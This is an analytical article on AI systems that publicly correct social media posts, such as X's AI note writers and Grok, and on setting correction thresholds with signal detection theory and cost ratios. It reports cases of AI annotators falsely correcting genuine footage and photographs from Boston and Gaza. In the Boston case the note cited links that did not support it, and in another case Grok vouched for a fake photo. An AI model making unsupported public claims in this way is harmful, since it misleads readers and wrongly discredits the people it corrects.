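# When an AI should publicly correct people: false corrections, missed errors and where to set the threshold

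## What does it mean for an AI to correct people in public, and how can it go wrong?

A social media company can delete a false post, or it can leave the post up and attach a correction. Since 2025, AI systems have written a fast-growing share of these corrections, especially on X (formerly Twitter). An *annotator* is any system that publicly attaches a correction, note, label or reply to someone else's post. It can fail by correcting an accurate post or by failing to correct a false one.

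### One post and four outcomes

On October 18, 2025, a large crowd gathered on Boston Common for a "No Kings" protest against President Trump. MSNBC's aerial footage of the crowd circulated on X, and an AI account with the alias Zesty Walnut Grackle drafted a note that wrongly dated the clip to a 2017 protest. PolitiFact (2025) pointed out that four Boston-area television stations and one in New Hampshire had carried similar footage live on October 18. The bot had supplied three links, but BBC Verify, quoted in The Alaska Current (2025), found that none of them supported its claim about the footage.

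Since the clip was genuine, attaching the note to it would be a *false correction* (a false positive, or false alarm), and leaving it alone would be a *right silence*. If someone had passed off old footage as new, the same note would be a *right correction*, and silence would be a *missed error* (a false negative). It was plausible to suspect this, since Lead Stories' *Fact Check* (2025) traced raw footage of a 2017 Boston counter-protest that had been on YouTube for eight years.

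There are real examples of the other outcomes too. In June 2025, during protests in Los Angeles, Senator Ted Cruz posted a video of violence, and Grok, the chatbot built into X, replied that the footage probably dated from May 30, 2020. An account in the AI Incident Database treats this as a successful debunking. *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Grok repeatedly identified an altered photograph of a White House dinner as authentic, while ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it. That counts as a missed error, though vouching for a fake is worse than saying nothing.

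The Boston case is more complicated than this scheme suggests, because X never displayed the note publicly. The screenshot that Lead Stories examined gave its status as "Not shown on X. Needs ratings". So the AI writer made a false correction, but the system as a whole, including its human raters, published nothing. That was more by default than by judgement, since CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025) found that well over three-quarters of the notes written since that September were still unrated. Screenshots of the draft spread anyway, and Cruz relied on them in a since-deleted post that accused Democrats of passing off old footage. Any count of an annotator's errors therefore has to specify whether it covers what the AI drafts or what the public is meant to see.

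### The basic rates

Suppose an annotator looks at 100 posts, of which 20 are false or misleading. It corrects 15 of those and 4 of the 80 accurate ones.

| | Post is false or misleading | Post is accurate |
|---|---|---|
| **Annotator corrects it** | Right correction: 15 | False correction: 4 |
| **Annotator stays silent** | Missed error: 5 | Right silence: 76 |

We can calculate four rates from these counts. The last column below shows them for the same annotator after 900 more posts, all accurate.

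| Rate | Definition | 100 posts | 1,000 posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of posts that are false or misleading | 20/100 = 20% | 20/1,000 = 2% |
| Detection rate | Share of false or misleading posts that get a correction | 15/20 = 75% | 15/20 = 75% |
| False correction rate | Share of accurate posts that get a correction | 4/80 = 5% | 49/980 = 5% |
| Precision | Share of corrections that are right | 15/19 = 79% | 15/64 = 23% |

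When few posts are false, most of an annotator's corrections can be wrong even if it is as good as ever at telling false posts from accurate ones. If the base rate of false posts is *b*, and the annotator corrects a fraction *d* of false posts and *f* of accurate ones, then its precision, the share of its corrections that are right, is *bd* / (*bd* + (1 − *b*)*f*). When *b* is small enough, wrong corrections outnumber right ones. An annotator that does well on posts users have already flagged as suspicious can therefore do badly on the whole platform, and a precision figure means little without the base rate in the posts used to measure it.

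A system can also have high precision while missing many errors. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, cite an earlier study of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines on X, which found 97% of the examined notes entirely accurate. That is roughly a measure of precision. For detection, Mantzarlis (2026), in *Meta says Community Notes is bigger than fact-checking*, looked for notes on posts that the US bureau of the news agency AFP had fact-checked since April 2025, and found them on 20.5% of the posts on X and 3.0% of those on Instagram. The two studies cover different posts, and the posts AFP checks are not a random sample of falsehoods, so it would be wrong to multiply these percentages together. Still, they suggest that the notes are usually accurate but that most false posts don't get one. The false correction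 rate is the hardest of the four measures to estimate from outside, since it requires a count of the accurate posts that the annotator considered and chose not to correct.

Sorting posts into "accurate" and "false or misleading" is a simplification that makes the table's arithmetic possible, but people who score the same posts will put some of them in different columns. Cruz's Los Angeles video was real footage, but the suggestion that it was new was misleading. Much of what annotators correct is like this. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a study of seven months of data by the think tank R Street Institute, found that AI writers marked 80.3% of their notes as addressing "missing important context" and 67.9% as addressing a factual error (a writer can tick both). Fair people differ on whether missing context makes a post misleading, and raters' most common complaint about AI notes was that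 they were unnecessary. Other posts can't yet be settled as true or false when they appear. DiResta (2026) notes in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that election rumours are potent partly because some of them turn out to be true.

### Who decides that the annotator speaks

In Community Notes, the correction programme on X, an AI can only propose notes. Volunteer contributors rate its draft, and the note appears under the post for everyone only if contributors who usually disagree find it helpful. Miller and colleagues, who work on the programme, describe this as a founding principle: users, not the platform or an AI, control which notes show. The Week's *A new era for fact checking on social media* (2025) reported that X announced its AI note writers with the slogan "Humans still in charge". The slogan is a fair description of how notes are chosen for public display, but it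 is less true of drafts, which contributors can see and screenshot before anyone has approved them.

Grok replies publicly when a user tags it in a thread, often with a question such as "is this true?", and no human checks the answer before it appears. The AI search company Perplexity runs a similar account. Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, collected 169,137 of these exchanges from March to May 2025. About four in five requests were replies in existing threads. Requests to verify a claim made up 17.8% of the total, and requests for other information made up 36.6%.

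The two designs allow different kinds of error. R Street found that AI note writers can submit a note only on a post they classify as misleading, so the worst they can do with a false post is leave it alone. Grok has to answer once a user has asked, and it may endorse the false post, as it did with the altered dinner photograph.

Automatic labels reach readers without any human decision. X is developing labels that tell readers whether and how someone used AI to make a post, and why the system flagged it. *X experiments with expanded AI transparency labels* (Hutchinson, 2026) covers an industry event where X's head of brand safety said the company now relies more on automated tagging because it is much faster. Creators can dispute a label, and Hutchinson expects false positives to annoy them. That worry is realistic. In October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) reported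 that Google's AI-image detector had flagged five images shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, though the people who posted them said otherwise. Google updated the tool. Such a detector shows its results to people who consult it, but if a platform had used it to label posts, the same five mistakes would have appeared under the politicians' posts.

In practice these designs overlap. According to Engadget's *X's latest Community Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft* (2026), in February 2026 X began testing "collaborative notes", in which Grok drafts a note at an experienced human contributor's request and other contributors then rate and improve it. X also treats questions like "@grok is this true?" as a sign that a post may need a note when it chooses which posts to show AI note writers.

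### From Birdwatch to AI note writers

Community Notes began in January 2021 as a Twitter pilot named Birdwatch. A small group of US users wrote the notes, which appeared only on a separate site. In November 2022 the company renamed the programme and, by R Street's account, began to show highly rated notes beneath posts. It expanded to other countries over the next two years. Meta, TikTok and YouTube have since built similar schemes. Meta's scheme has replaced professional fact-checking on its platforms in the United States, and Meta's *Community Notes* (2026) lists sixteen Latin American countries where the company started tests that September.

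X opened note writing to AI developers in July 2025 and admitted the first AI writer on September 2. By autumn, the account behind the Boston note was the programme's top contributor. Indicator's *An AI bot is now the top contributor to Community Notes* reports that contributors had rated 174 of its 1,143 notes helpful, compared with 105 of 443 for the leading human. But according to CJR, the eight official AI accounts together wrote only 5 to 10 percent of the notes visible each day.

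That share rose to 13.9% of displayed notes between September 2025 and March 2026, according to R Street. Indicator calculated that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of displayed notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Miller and colleagues report that a single system, the Community Writer, produced 52% in June.

DiResta, who built an independent note writer for the 2026 midterm elections, found that X runs the six AI writers that dominate the programme. Miller and colleagues confirm that the Community Writer belongs to X and operates through several accounts. Indicator had described the people behind the AI accounts as a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers, which was wrong for most of the accounts' output. X now drafts about half of the corrections that readers see under posts on its platform, though human raters still decide which ones appear.

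### Why it matters that the correction is public

When a chatbot gives a wrong answer in private, it misleads one person, who can push back, but a wrong answer under a public post can mislead other readers too. In the summer of 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders posted pictures of a starving child and the child's mother in Gaza. A user asked Grok what year the pictures were from, and Grok answered that they showed a hospital in Yemen in 2016. DW's *Fact check* (2025) established from the records of the agency that distributed them that the photographs were days old and from Gaza City, but by then users had flooded the post with Grok's claim.

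A public correction also affects the person being corrected. When the French lawmaker Aymeric Caron shared another genuine photograph from Gaza, Grok said it was taken in Yemen in 2018, and people accused Caron of spreading disinformation. *Grok, is that Gaza?* (Orsini and Mahieddine, 2025) also reports that Grok eventually acknowledged the mistake but repeated it the next day. Meanwhile, platforms have made notes harder to overlook. When a post receives a note, Meta notifies the post's author and some of the people who reposted or commented on it. The author cannot remove the note but can request another review, during which the note stays up. Elon Musk announced that X would send users direct messages about posts that receive a note (Campbell, 2026, *Elon Musk says X will DM you about posts*).

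The annotator also risks its reputation, because its mistakes stay public and people can judge it by them. Full Fact's *No, a Met Police video of the 'Unite the Kingdom' rally* quotes a public reply in which Grok admitted misdating genuine Metropolitan Police footage of a September 2025 rally to 2020. Zesty Walnut Grackle also posted a screenshot of its own Boston note and acknowledged that the video was from 2025.

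Journalists noticed these cases, which are probably not typical. Bobek and colleagues found that Grok's replies usually reach small audiences and seldom go beyond the user who asked, so most false corrections of this sort presumably do little damage. But a correction can spread beyond the people who first see it. The Boston draft was visible only to certain X users, yet it still reached a senator's followers. Grok also repeated the 2017 date in some of its replies, and BBC Verify concluded that it had apparently taken the date from the unapproved draft.

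## How does the right threshold follow from the costs of the two errors?

An annotator could avoid all false corrections by never commenting, or catch every error by correcting every post, but neither would be useful. Somebody therefore has to decide how strong the evidence against a post must be before the annotator corrects it. The standard framework for this decision is *signal detection theory*, which engineers developed in the 1940s and 1950s to pick electronic signals out of noise. Psychologists and medical researchers later adopted it.

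### Scores that overlap

Suppose an annotator gives every post a score, and a higher score means stronger evidence that the post is false. Evidence is ambiguous, so a genuine clip that resembles old footage can score higher than a careful fake. The distributions of scores for accurate and false posts therefore overlap. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) illustrates the same overlap with glaucoma, an eye disease that tends to raise the pressure inside the eye. In its example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading of 25 could come from either.

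The annotator therefore needs a cutoff, called the *criterion*, and corrects posts that score above it. Raising the criterion lowers both the detection rate and the false correction rate, so moving it in either direction reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

The size of this trade-off depends on how much the two curves overlap. The usual measure is *d-prime*, the distance between the curves' averages in standard deviations (a measure of how spread out each curve is). At a d-prime of 0, the curves coincide and the score can't distinguish false posts from accurate ones. At a d-prime of 2, if both curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, the average false post scores higher than about 98% of accurate posts. Still, with the criterion halfway between the two averages, the annotator catches 84% of false posts and wrongly corrects 16% of accurate ones. If its designers raise the criterion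 to the score of the average false post, it wrongly corrects only 2.3% of accurate posts but misses half of the false ones.

The *ROC curve* (short for "receiver operating characteristic") plots the detection rate against the false correction rate for every possible criterion. Each annotator has one such curve, and choosing a criterion means choosing a point on it. Swets and colleagues give an example from breast cancer screening. If doctors order further tests whenever the probability of cancer exceeds 5%, they might catch 80 of 100 cancers and send 20 of 100 healthy women for tests. Lowering the cutoff to 2% might catch 95 cancers and send 50 healthy women for tests. *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (Meyer and Kuchar, 2020) gives a formula for calculating d-prime from any such pair of rates. In the screening example, d-prime is 1.68 at the 5% cutoff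 and 1.64 at the 2% cutoff, so the doctors are about equally good at telling cancer from healthy tissue at both cutoffs and differ only in how readily they order further tests.

### From costs to a probability

To choose a point on the curve we need to know how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that a particular post is false, given everything the annotator knows about it. Let C_F be the cost of a false correction and C_M the cost of a missed error. If the annotator corrects the post, it makes a false correction with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_F. If it stays silent, the expected cost is *p* × C_M. Correcting is the cheaper option when

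(1 − *p*) × C_F < *p* × C_M,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_F / (C_F + C_M).

If the two errors are equally bad, the annotator should correct any post that is more likely false than not. If a false correction is four times as bad as a missed error, the threshold is 4/5, or 80%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 90%. Only the ratio matters, which helps because people can often say that one mistake is a few times worse than another even when they can't put a number on how bad either one is.

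*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), which describes how a team at Facebook assesses automated decisions, derives the same rule. Its example is a doctor who considers an untreated cancer four times as bad as unnecessary chemotherapy, which puts the threshold at 20%. Count each unnecessary treatment as 1 unit of harm and each missed cancer as 4. If eight patients each have a 25% risk, treating them all means six unnecessary treatments, or 6 units of harm. Treating none means two missed cancers, or 8 units, so the doctor should treat. If six patients each have a risk of about 16%, treating them all does 5 units of harm and treating none does 4, so the doctor should not treat. The doctor's threshold is low because a missed cancer is the worse error. If the owners of a public annotator worry more about false corrections than missed errors, its threshold will be above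 50%.

Each cost in the formula is a difference between two costs. *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* (2026), a paper on diagnosing an irregular heartbeat, sets out the general version. In the terms used here, C_F is the cost of correcting an accurate post minus the cost of leaving it alone, and C_M is the cost of leaving a false post alone minus the cost of correcting it. The second subtraction is easy to forget. Suppose a false post does 10 units of harm if nobody corrects it and 7 units if somebody does, because many readers never see the correction or don't believe it. Then C_M is 3, not 10. C_M is also smaller when a correction comes late, because it prevents less of the harm. An argument for a low threshold based on the damage that lies do online therefore has to show how much of that damage a correction would prevent.

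Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, warns that people can easily assign contradictory costs if they measure them from different starting points. Elkan's analysis also implies that if correcting false posts did no good, while false corrections still did harm, the best policy would be never to correct anything, however good the evidence.

The rule above assumes that the annotator knows *p*. Often it has only a score, and the same score can mean different things in different places. The bridge is the *likelihood ratio*: how many times more common a given score is among false posts than among accurate ones. Bayes' theorem gives the odds that a post is false as the odds before looking at it, *b*/(1 − *b*) for a base rate *b*, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. Putting this into the rule, the annotator should correct a post when

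likelihood ratio > ((1 − *b*)/*b*) × (C_F/C_M).

Meyer and Kuchar use this form, which separates two things people often confuse. The first factor is a fact about the feed, and the second is a judgement about harm. The probability threshold depends only on the judgement about harm, but the criterion on the score depends on both factors. An annotator that moves to a different feed therefore needs a new criterion, even if its designers' judgement about harm hasn't changed.

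### One annotator in two feeds

To see how large the adjustment can be, suppose the annotator with a d-prime of 2 gives the average accurate post a score of −1 and the average false post a score of +1. On this scale, the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio is d-prime times the score, so here it is twice the score. Suppose also that a false correction is four times as bad as a missed error, so the probability threshold is 80% throughout.

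Half the posts in the first feed are false, as might be the case if it consisted of posts that users have already reported. The likelihood ratio has to exceed (0.5/0.5) × 4 = 4. The logarithm of 4 is 1.39, and the criterion is half of that, a score of 0.69. This is 0.31 standard deviations below the average false post, so the annotator catches 62% of false posts. It is 1.69 standard deviations above the average accurate post, so the annotator wrongly corrects 4.5% of those. Precision is 0.5 × 0.62 / (0.5 × 0.62 + 0.5 × 0.045), or 93%.

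Only 5% of posts in the second feed are false, so the likelihood ratio has to exceed (0.95/0.05) × 4 = 76. The logarithm of 76 is 4.33, which puts the criterion at 2.17, or 1.17 standard deviations above the average false post. The annotator therefore catches only 12% of false posts and wrongly corrects 0.08% of accurate ones. Precision is 0.05 × 0.122 / (0.05 × 0.122 + 0.95 × 0.00077), or 89%.

If the annotator's operators forget to move the criterion, it still catches 62% of false posts in the second feed and wrongly corrects 4.5% of accurate ones. But accurate posts in that feed are 19 times as common as false ones, so precision falls to 0.05 × 0.62 / (0.05 × 0.62 + 0.95 × 0.045), or 42%. The table gives the results for 100,000 posts in each feed, with a weight of 1 for each missed error and 4 for each false correction.

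| | 50% false, best criterion | 5% false, best criterion | 5% false, criterion unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion (score) | 0.69 | 2.17 | 0.69 |
| Right corrections | 31,026 | 610 | 3,103 |
| False corrections | 2,261 | 74 | 4,295 |
| Missed errors | 18,974 | 4,390 | 1,897 |
| Precision | 93% | 89% | 42% |
| Total cost | 28,018 | 4,686 | 19,077 |
| Cost of never correcting | 50,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |

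The last two rows matter most. In the first feed, the annotator removes almost half of the harm of staying silent. In the second, even the best criterion removes only about 6% of it, because the annotator can rarely be confident enough to post a correction. With the old criterion, the annotator does nearly four times as much harm as one that stays silent. So a tool that works well on reported posts can do more harm than good when a platform applies it to every post.

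The threshold is the lowest chance of being false at which the annotator corrects a post, while precision is the share of all its corrections that are right. In the first feed, the annotator's precision is 93%, but it corrects posts that have only an 80% chance of being false. Precision is higher than the threshold because it includes many easy cases. In the second feed with the old criterion, the weakest case that the annotator corrects has only a 17% chance of being false. Bakalar and colleagues propose measuring the threshold directly by taking posts with scores near the cutoff and checking how many really break the rules. They call the result the *implied threshold*, and it shows the cost ratio the system is in effect using, even if nobody chose that ratio.

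We can do the same calculation for the imaginary annotator in the previous chapter's tables, which caught 75% of false posts and wrongly corrected 5% of accurate ones. If its scores follow bell curves, its d-prime is 2.3 and it corrects posts with a likelihood ratio above about 3.1. At a base rate of 20%, that threshold makes sense if a false correction is about three-quarters as bad as a missed error, but at 2% it makes sense only if a false correction is a sixteenth as bad. Hardly anyone who runs a public annotator would defend the second ratio, but it is easy to end up with it by accident.

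An annotator that outputs probabilities needs a similar adjustment. Elkan gives a formula for converting a probability that is right at one base rate into one that is right at another. In the example, an 80% chance that a post is false in the first feed becomes a 17% chance in the second. The conversion assumes that false posts look the same in both feeds, and that accurate posts do too. I expect this assumption to fail fairly often, since an open feed contains jokes, opinions and private anecdotes that users seldom report. The conversion also assumes that the original probability was right, which is a separate question for AI models.

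People don't seem to make these adjustments well by instinct. Meyer and Kuchar review many experiments in which people shift their cutoffs too little when signals become rarer or the payoffs change, a pattern researchers call "sluggish beta". The experiments involved tasks like inspecting products and reading dental images, not judging posts, but they are still a reason to calculate the criterion instead of relying on experienced staff to set it by instinct.

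### A different threshold or a better annotator

When an annotator makes too many false corrections, its designers can raise the threshold or improve its discrimination, for example with better search tools or a stronger model. Raising the threshold is quick, but it moves the annotator along its ROC curve, so the annotator will miss more errors. Better discrimination moves the whole curve, so the annotator can make fewer false corrections and also miss fewer errors. If the annotator in the example improved from a d-prime of 2 to 3, then at its best criterion in the first feed it would catch 85% of false posts instead of 62% and wrongly correct 2.5% of accurate ones instead of 4.5%.

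In the second feed, the better annotator catches 52% of false posts at its best threshold, up from 12%, but its false correction rate also rises, from 0.08% to 0.16%. People who judged it only by its false corrections would conclude that it had become worse. It could have caught 43% with no increase in false corrections, but the total cost is lower at 52% because the additional correct corrections outweigh the additional false ones.

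Developers can also build the trade-off into training. *FactGuard* (2026) describes an AI system that detects misinformation in videos and has an adjustable penalty for each kind of error. Raising the penalty on false positives made its "fake" verdicts more precise and modestly reduced the share of fakes it caught. Raising the penalty on misses did the opposite. Adjusting the penalties effectively changes the threshold, which lets developers control the balance between the two errors, but they still have to decide what that balance should be.

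Adding a human check can improve discrimination, though the gain can be small. Meyer and Kuchar calculated the best possible performance of a person who sees a machine's yes-or-no alert and also has independent information. If the person and the machine each have a d-prime of 1, together they reach about 1.3. If the machine has a d-prime of 2 and the person has 1, together they reach only 2.06, and a person who gives the alert too little weight can make the pair perform worse than the machine alone. A human reviewer is most useful when they are about as good as the machine and look at different evidence.

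In January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that the company would tune its filters "to require much higher confidence before taking down content", according to the video transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. Techdirt's *The Good, The Bad, And The Stupid In Meta’s New Content Moderation* quotes him calling the change a trade-off and saying "we're going to catch less bad stuff" while removing fewer innocent people's posts. Techdirt took the announcement as a tacit admission that Meta's AI could not handle nuanced moderation at scale. In this chapter's terms, that criticism is about discrimination, the AI's ability to tell bad posts from acceptable ones, which a higher threshold does not improve.

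The change concerned the removal of posts. A wrongful removal silences somebody, while a mistaken note leaves the post in place for readers to judge, so a threshold that suits one need not suit the other. But the episode shows how hard it is to see the effect of a threshold change in the results. Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company was removing millions of items a day in December 2024, and that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes. By the end of March 2025, it had halved mistakes in the United States. The prevalence of violating content stayed about the same in most categories, but on Facebook, bullying and harassment rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, and violent and graphic content rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%.

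Meta appears to have halved one error with almost no increase in the other. The figures are compatible with a real improvement in telling violating posts from acceptable ones, but we can't determine from them how much of the change came from that and how much from the threshold. In the same period, Meta raised thresholds, used additional signals to make some of its classifiers more accurate, and turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes. It also acted on fewer posts in many policy areas, and a company that removes fewer posts will make fewer wrongful removals even if each removal is as likely to be wrong as before. Meta attributes part of the rise in graphic content to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and the rise in bullying to a spike of sharing in March.

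### Capping false corrections

If designers can't agree on the cost ratio that all of this requires, they can instead set a limit on the false correction rate and catch as many false posts as possible within it. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson worked out the theory in 1933. The annotator should start with the posts that have the highest likelihood ratios and work down until it reaches the limit. This rule therefore ranks posts in the same order as the cost rule and differs only in where it stops.

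The operators of ClueBot NG, a program that automatically undoes vandalism on Wikipedia, choose a false positive rate, which determines how much vandalism the program catches. During a trial in November 2010 the rate was 0.25%, and some editors were unhappy that the bot had undone their good-faith edits. One complained on Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010) of feeling like "prey to a machine" and of how hard it was to appeal. The reply was that false positives were essentially inevitable and that people had generally accepted 0.25% as reasonable.

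The maintainers later settled on a cap of 0.1%, at which they say the bot catches about 40% of vandalism, compared with 55% at an older setting of 1%. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 edits are vandalism. At 1%, the bot undoes 2,750 acts of vandalism and 950 good edits. At 0.1%, it undoes 2,000 and 95. The stricter setting misses 750 more acts of vandalism but spares 855 good edits. Choosing a cap therefore means weighing one error against the other, even if nobody states the weights. The 0.1% cap is better if undoing a good edit is at least 0.88 times as bad as missing an act of vandalism. Most Wikipedians would presumably say it is worse than that, since human editors can still catch what the bot misses.

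The effect of a cap on the false correction rate also depends on how many posts in the feed are false. With a 1% cap, the annotator in the worked example catches 37% of false posts in either feed. Where half the posts are false, its precision is 97% and it corrects only posts that are at least 93% likely to be false. Where 5% are false, it still meets the cap, but it corrects posts that are as little as 43% likely to be false. Its precision there is 66%, so about a third of the corrections readers see are wrong. A cap therefore makes most sense for a system like ClueBot NG, which does one job in one place and whose maintainers can check its errors against a large sample of edits.

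It also matters which rate the cap applies to. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says that in one quarter of 2025 Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of the content that people produced on Facebook and Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its enforcement at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, so roughly one action in eleven or twelve was a mistake. The two figures are consistent because nearly all content breaks no rules and Meta takes no action on it. The first figure sounds much better, but with hundreds of billions of items in a quarter, a cap of 0.1% would still permit hundreds of millions of wrongful removals.

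### Whose costs, and for which posts?

Some false corrections and missed errors do more harm than others, though we have treated each kind as uniform so far. A wrong note under a genuine photograph of a starving child does more harm than a wrong note about a film's release date, and a false claim about drug doses is more dangerous than one about a celebrity's height. The formula can account for these differences if the annotator can tell the cases apart. Elkan gives the example of a bank deciding whether to refuse a credit card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 in annoyance, refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20, approving a fraudulent one loses the whole amount, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of it. For a $10 payment, the bank should refuse if the probability of fraud exceeds 40%. For a $1,000 payment, the threshold is below 4%, so the bank should refuse many payments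 that are almost certainly legitimate.

In a medical example, *From Confidence Scores to Decision Consequences* lowers the threshold for diagnosing an irregular heartbeat from 38% to 29% to 22% as the assumed probability of a stroke rises from 2.5% to 3.7% to 5.5%. An annotator could likewise use a lower threshold for posts about emergencies and a higher one for posts that neither accuse nor endanger anyone. Unlike a bank, which knows the size of a payment, an annotator has to guess how far a post will spread and what people will do after reading it. If it can't guess, it has to use one threshold based on the average costs of the two errors.

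When the cost of an error is uncertain, the threshold should be calculated from the average cost, not by averaging the thresholds for each possible cost. Suppose that a missed error costs 1 and a false correction costs either 2 or 6, with equal probability. The thresholds for the two cases are 67% and 86%, which average 76%. But the average cost of a false correction is 4, so the correct threshold is 80%. In *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives*, Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues (2015) modelled a commuter choosing between cycling and driving on a day when it may rain lightly or heavily. They also found that equal variation in a cost above and below its average moved the best criterion by unequal amounts.

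Disagreement about costs is a bigger problem than variation in them. In the feed where 5% of posts are false, someone who thinks the two errors equally bad would have the example annotator catch 32% of false posts, with a precision of 71%. Someone who thinks a false correction is ten times as bad as a missed error would have it catch 5%, with a precision of 95%. Both are using the formula correctly. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on allocating donated kidneys, deals with uncertain costs by evaluating its system at seven cost ratios, chosen in advance and ranging from 0.1 to 9. Developers of annotators could easily do this too. It would not settle the disagreement about costs, but it would show people the results of the cost ratio they favor.

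Some of the disagreement arises because the two errors hurt different people. An unnecessary treatment and a missed cancer both harm the patient. But a spam filter's false positives mainly hurt people who publish, and its misses mainly hurt people who read, as Bakalar and colleagues point out. Publishers would therefore want it to filter almost nothing, while readers would want it to filter much more. If a platform decides that a false positive is ten times as bad as a miss, the threshold is 91%, but Bakalar and colleagues stress that no ratio is the single right answer. The people an annotator corrects and the people who read its corrections have the same conflict. The annotator's owner may also care more about an embarrassing false correction than about a lie the annotator ignored.

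Even when everyone agrees on the ratio, the results can look unfair. Bakalar and colleagues argue that if an error is equally harmful whoever suffers it, the same probability threshold should apply to every group, although this will generally give the groups different error rates. In their hypothetical cancer example, a single threshold leaves 43% of men with cancer untreated, compared with 22% of women with cancer, because the disease is less common in men. They are right that forcing the rates to match would increase the total harm, but a single threshold can also produce very unequal error rates when an annotator takes a poster's community into account. Suppose that half the posts in one community are false and 5% in another, as in the two feeds above. With an 80% threshold for both, an accurate post in the first community is 58 times as likely to receive a false correction. An honest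 member of that community might reasonably object to being corrected because of what others there post, on evidence that would not have led to a correction in the other community.

The formula also assumes that the harm from one error doesn't depend on the others. If a run of false corrections makes readers stop believing the right ones, the hundredth mistake does more harm than the first, and the threshold should be higher than the damage to individual posts would suggest. The formula allows only two actions, but Swets and colleagues mention that a decision-maker with several graded responses can set several thresholds at once. An annotator that could ask a question or add a source might therefore do so well before it had the evidence to say that someone was wrong.

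## What does a false correction do to readers and to the person corrected?

The threshold for correcting someone publicly depends on how bad a false correction is compared with a missed error, which experiments can partly measure. A false correction can make readers doubt something true, and it can harm the person corrected. Researchers have measured the effect on readers fairly well, but their evidence on the harm to the person corrected is indirect, because most of the corrected people they followed had posted something false.

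### Readers believe wrong corrections too

In an early test reported in *Correcting What's True*, Vraga and Bode showed American students in 2017 and 2018 a simulated Facebook feed containing one of two health stories. The true story was about a tick whose bite makes people allergic to red meat, and the false one was that fluoride in tap water lowers intelligence. People in a pre-test had found both implausible, and both appeared to come from the same disreputable website. Two users replied with links to fact-checks whose headlines didn't reveal whether the story was true. In some feeds these users said the fact-checks confirmed the story, and in others they said the fact-checks debunked it.

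Students who saw the debunking replies believed the story less than students who saw the confirming ones, and the difference was about the same for the true story as for the false one. The debunking replies also made students less inclined to avoid areas with the ticks, so a false correction could leave people less careful about a real danger. But every student saw one kind of reply or the other, so the experiment can't show how much a false correction lowers belief and how much a confirmation raises it.

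Later experiments in the UK, Italy and Germany included posts without comments. *The Power of the Crowd* (Stöckel, Stöckli and colleagues, 2025) calls a false correction by another user a "miscorrection". Between July 2022 and February 2023, the researchers showed 6,621 people nine social media posts each, some true and some false, on subjects such as vaccines, climate change and 5G. They randomly showed each post either without comments or with comments disputing it. Participants rated the post's accuracy from 1 to 4 and said how likely they were to like or share it.

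The researchers also varied how strong the correction looked. In the UK, the critical comment had either up to 15 likes or more than 100. In Italy and Germany, the number of critical comments varied instead. In all three countries, some comments linked to a website that supported them, or seemed to. The table shows how much each version lowered the average accuracy rating compared with the same posts without comments.

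| Country and type of correction | Change for false posts | Change for true posts |
|---|---|---|
| UK, few likes | −0.10 | −0.05 (not significant) |
| UK, many likes | −0.13 | −0.17 |
| UK, many likes and a link | −0.11 | −0.10 |
| Italy, one critical comment | Not significant | −0.08 |
| Italy, several critical comments | −0.12 | −0.12 |
| Italy, one critical comment and a link | −0.12 | −0.07 |
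| Germany, one critical comment | −0.10 | Not tested |
| Germany, several critical comments | −0.14 | −0.14 |
| Germany, several critical comments and a link | −0.16 | −0.13 |

These effects are small. The average rating would fall by 0.12 if about one reader in eight lowered their rating by one step and everyone else ignored the comments. Both kinds of correction also made people less willing to like and share posts, though less consistently for the true ones.

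More likes, more comments and links made no consistent difference. These experiments suggest that few readers would have discounted the drafted note about the Boston protest for its weak evidence, even though none of its three links supported its claim about the footage. A respected news outlet's logo didn't protect true posts either. In Germany, true posts with such a logo and several critical comments scored 0.10 lower than posts with neither. This figure mixes the effects of the logo and the comments, and the comments alone may have lowered scores by more.

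Stöckel and colleagues think that readers skim, and that a doubt raised just after they read a claim stays with them no matter who raises it. This would explain why links and likes added so little, and why people who did well on a test of reflective thinking were not consistently more or less affected. It would also explain why wrong corrections work, since readers who don't examine a correction closely can't tell that it is wrong.

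### What the comparison implies for the threshold

Across the seven rows of the table with a figure in both columns, corrections lowered belief in false posts by an average of 0.126 points and in true posts by 0.111. A false correction therefore reduced the accuracy of readers' beliefs by about 0.9 times as much as a right correction improved it. The difference was not statistically significant.

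Both quantities are the right inputs for the cost formula because they measure the difference between correcting a post and leaving it alone. If readers' belief in the claim were all that mattered, C_F/C_M would be about 0.9 and the threshold 47%, so an annotator should correct almost any post that is more likely false than not. A threshold of 80% would be justified only if false corrections did other harms totalling about three and a half times the harm to readers' beliefs.

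This calculation treats a step away from the truth as equally harmful whether a reader doubts a true claim or believes a false one. That will be wrong for many individual posts, and it may be wrong on average. The experiments also tested comments from strangers, with ratings taken immediately afterwards. Notes displayed by the platform may influence readers more. The ratio of the two effects probably applies to such notes better than the sizes of the effects do.

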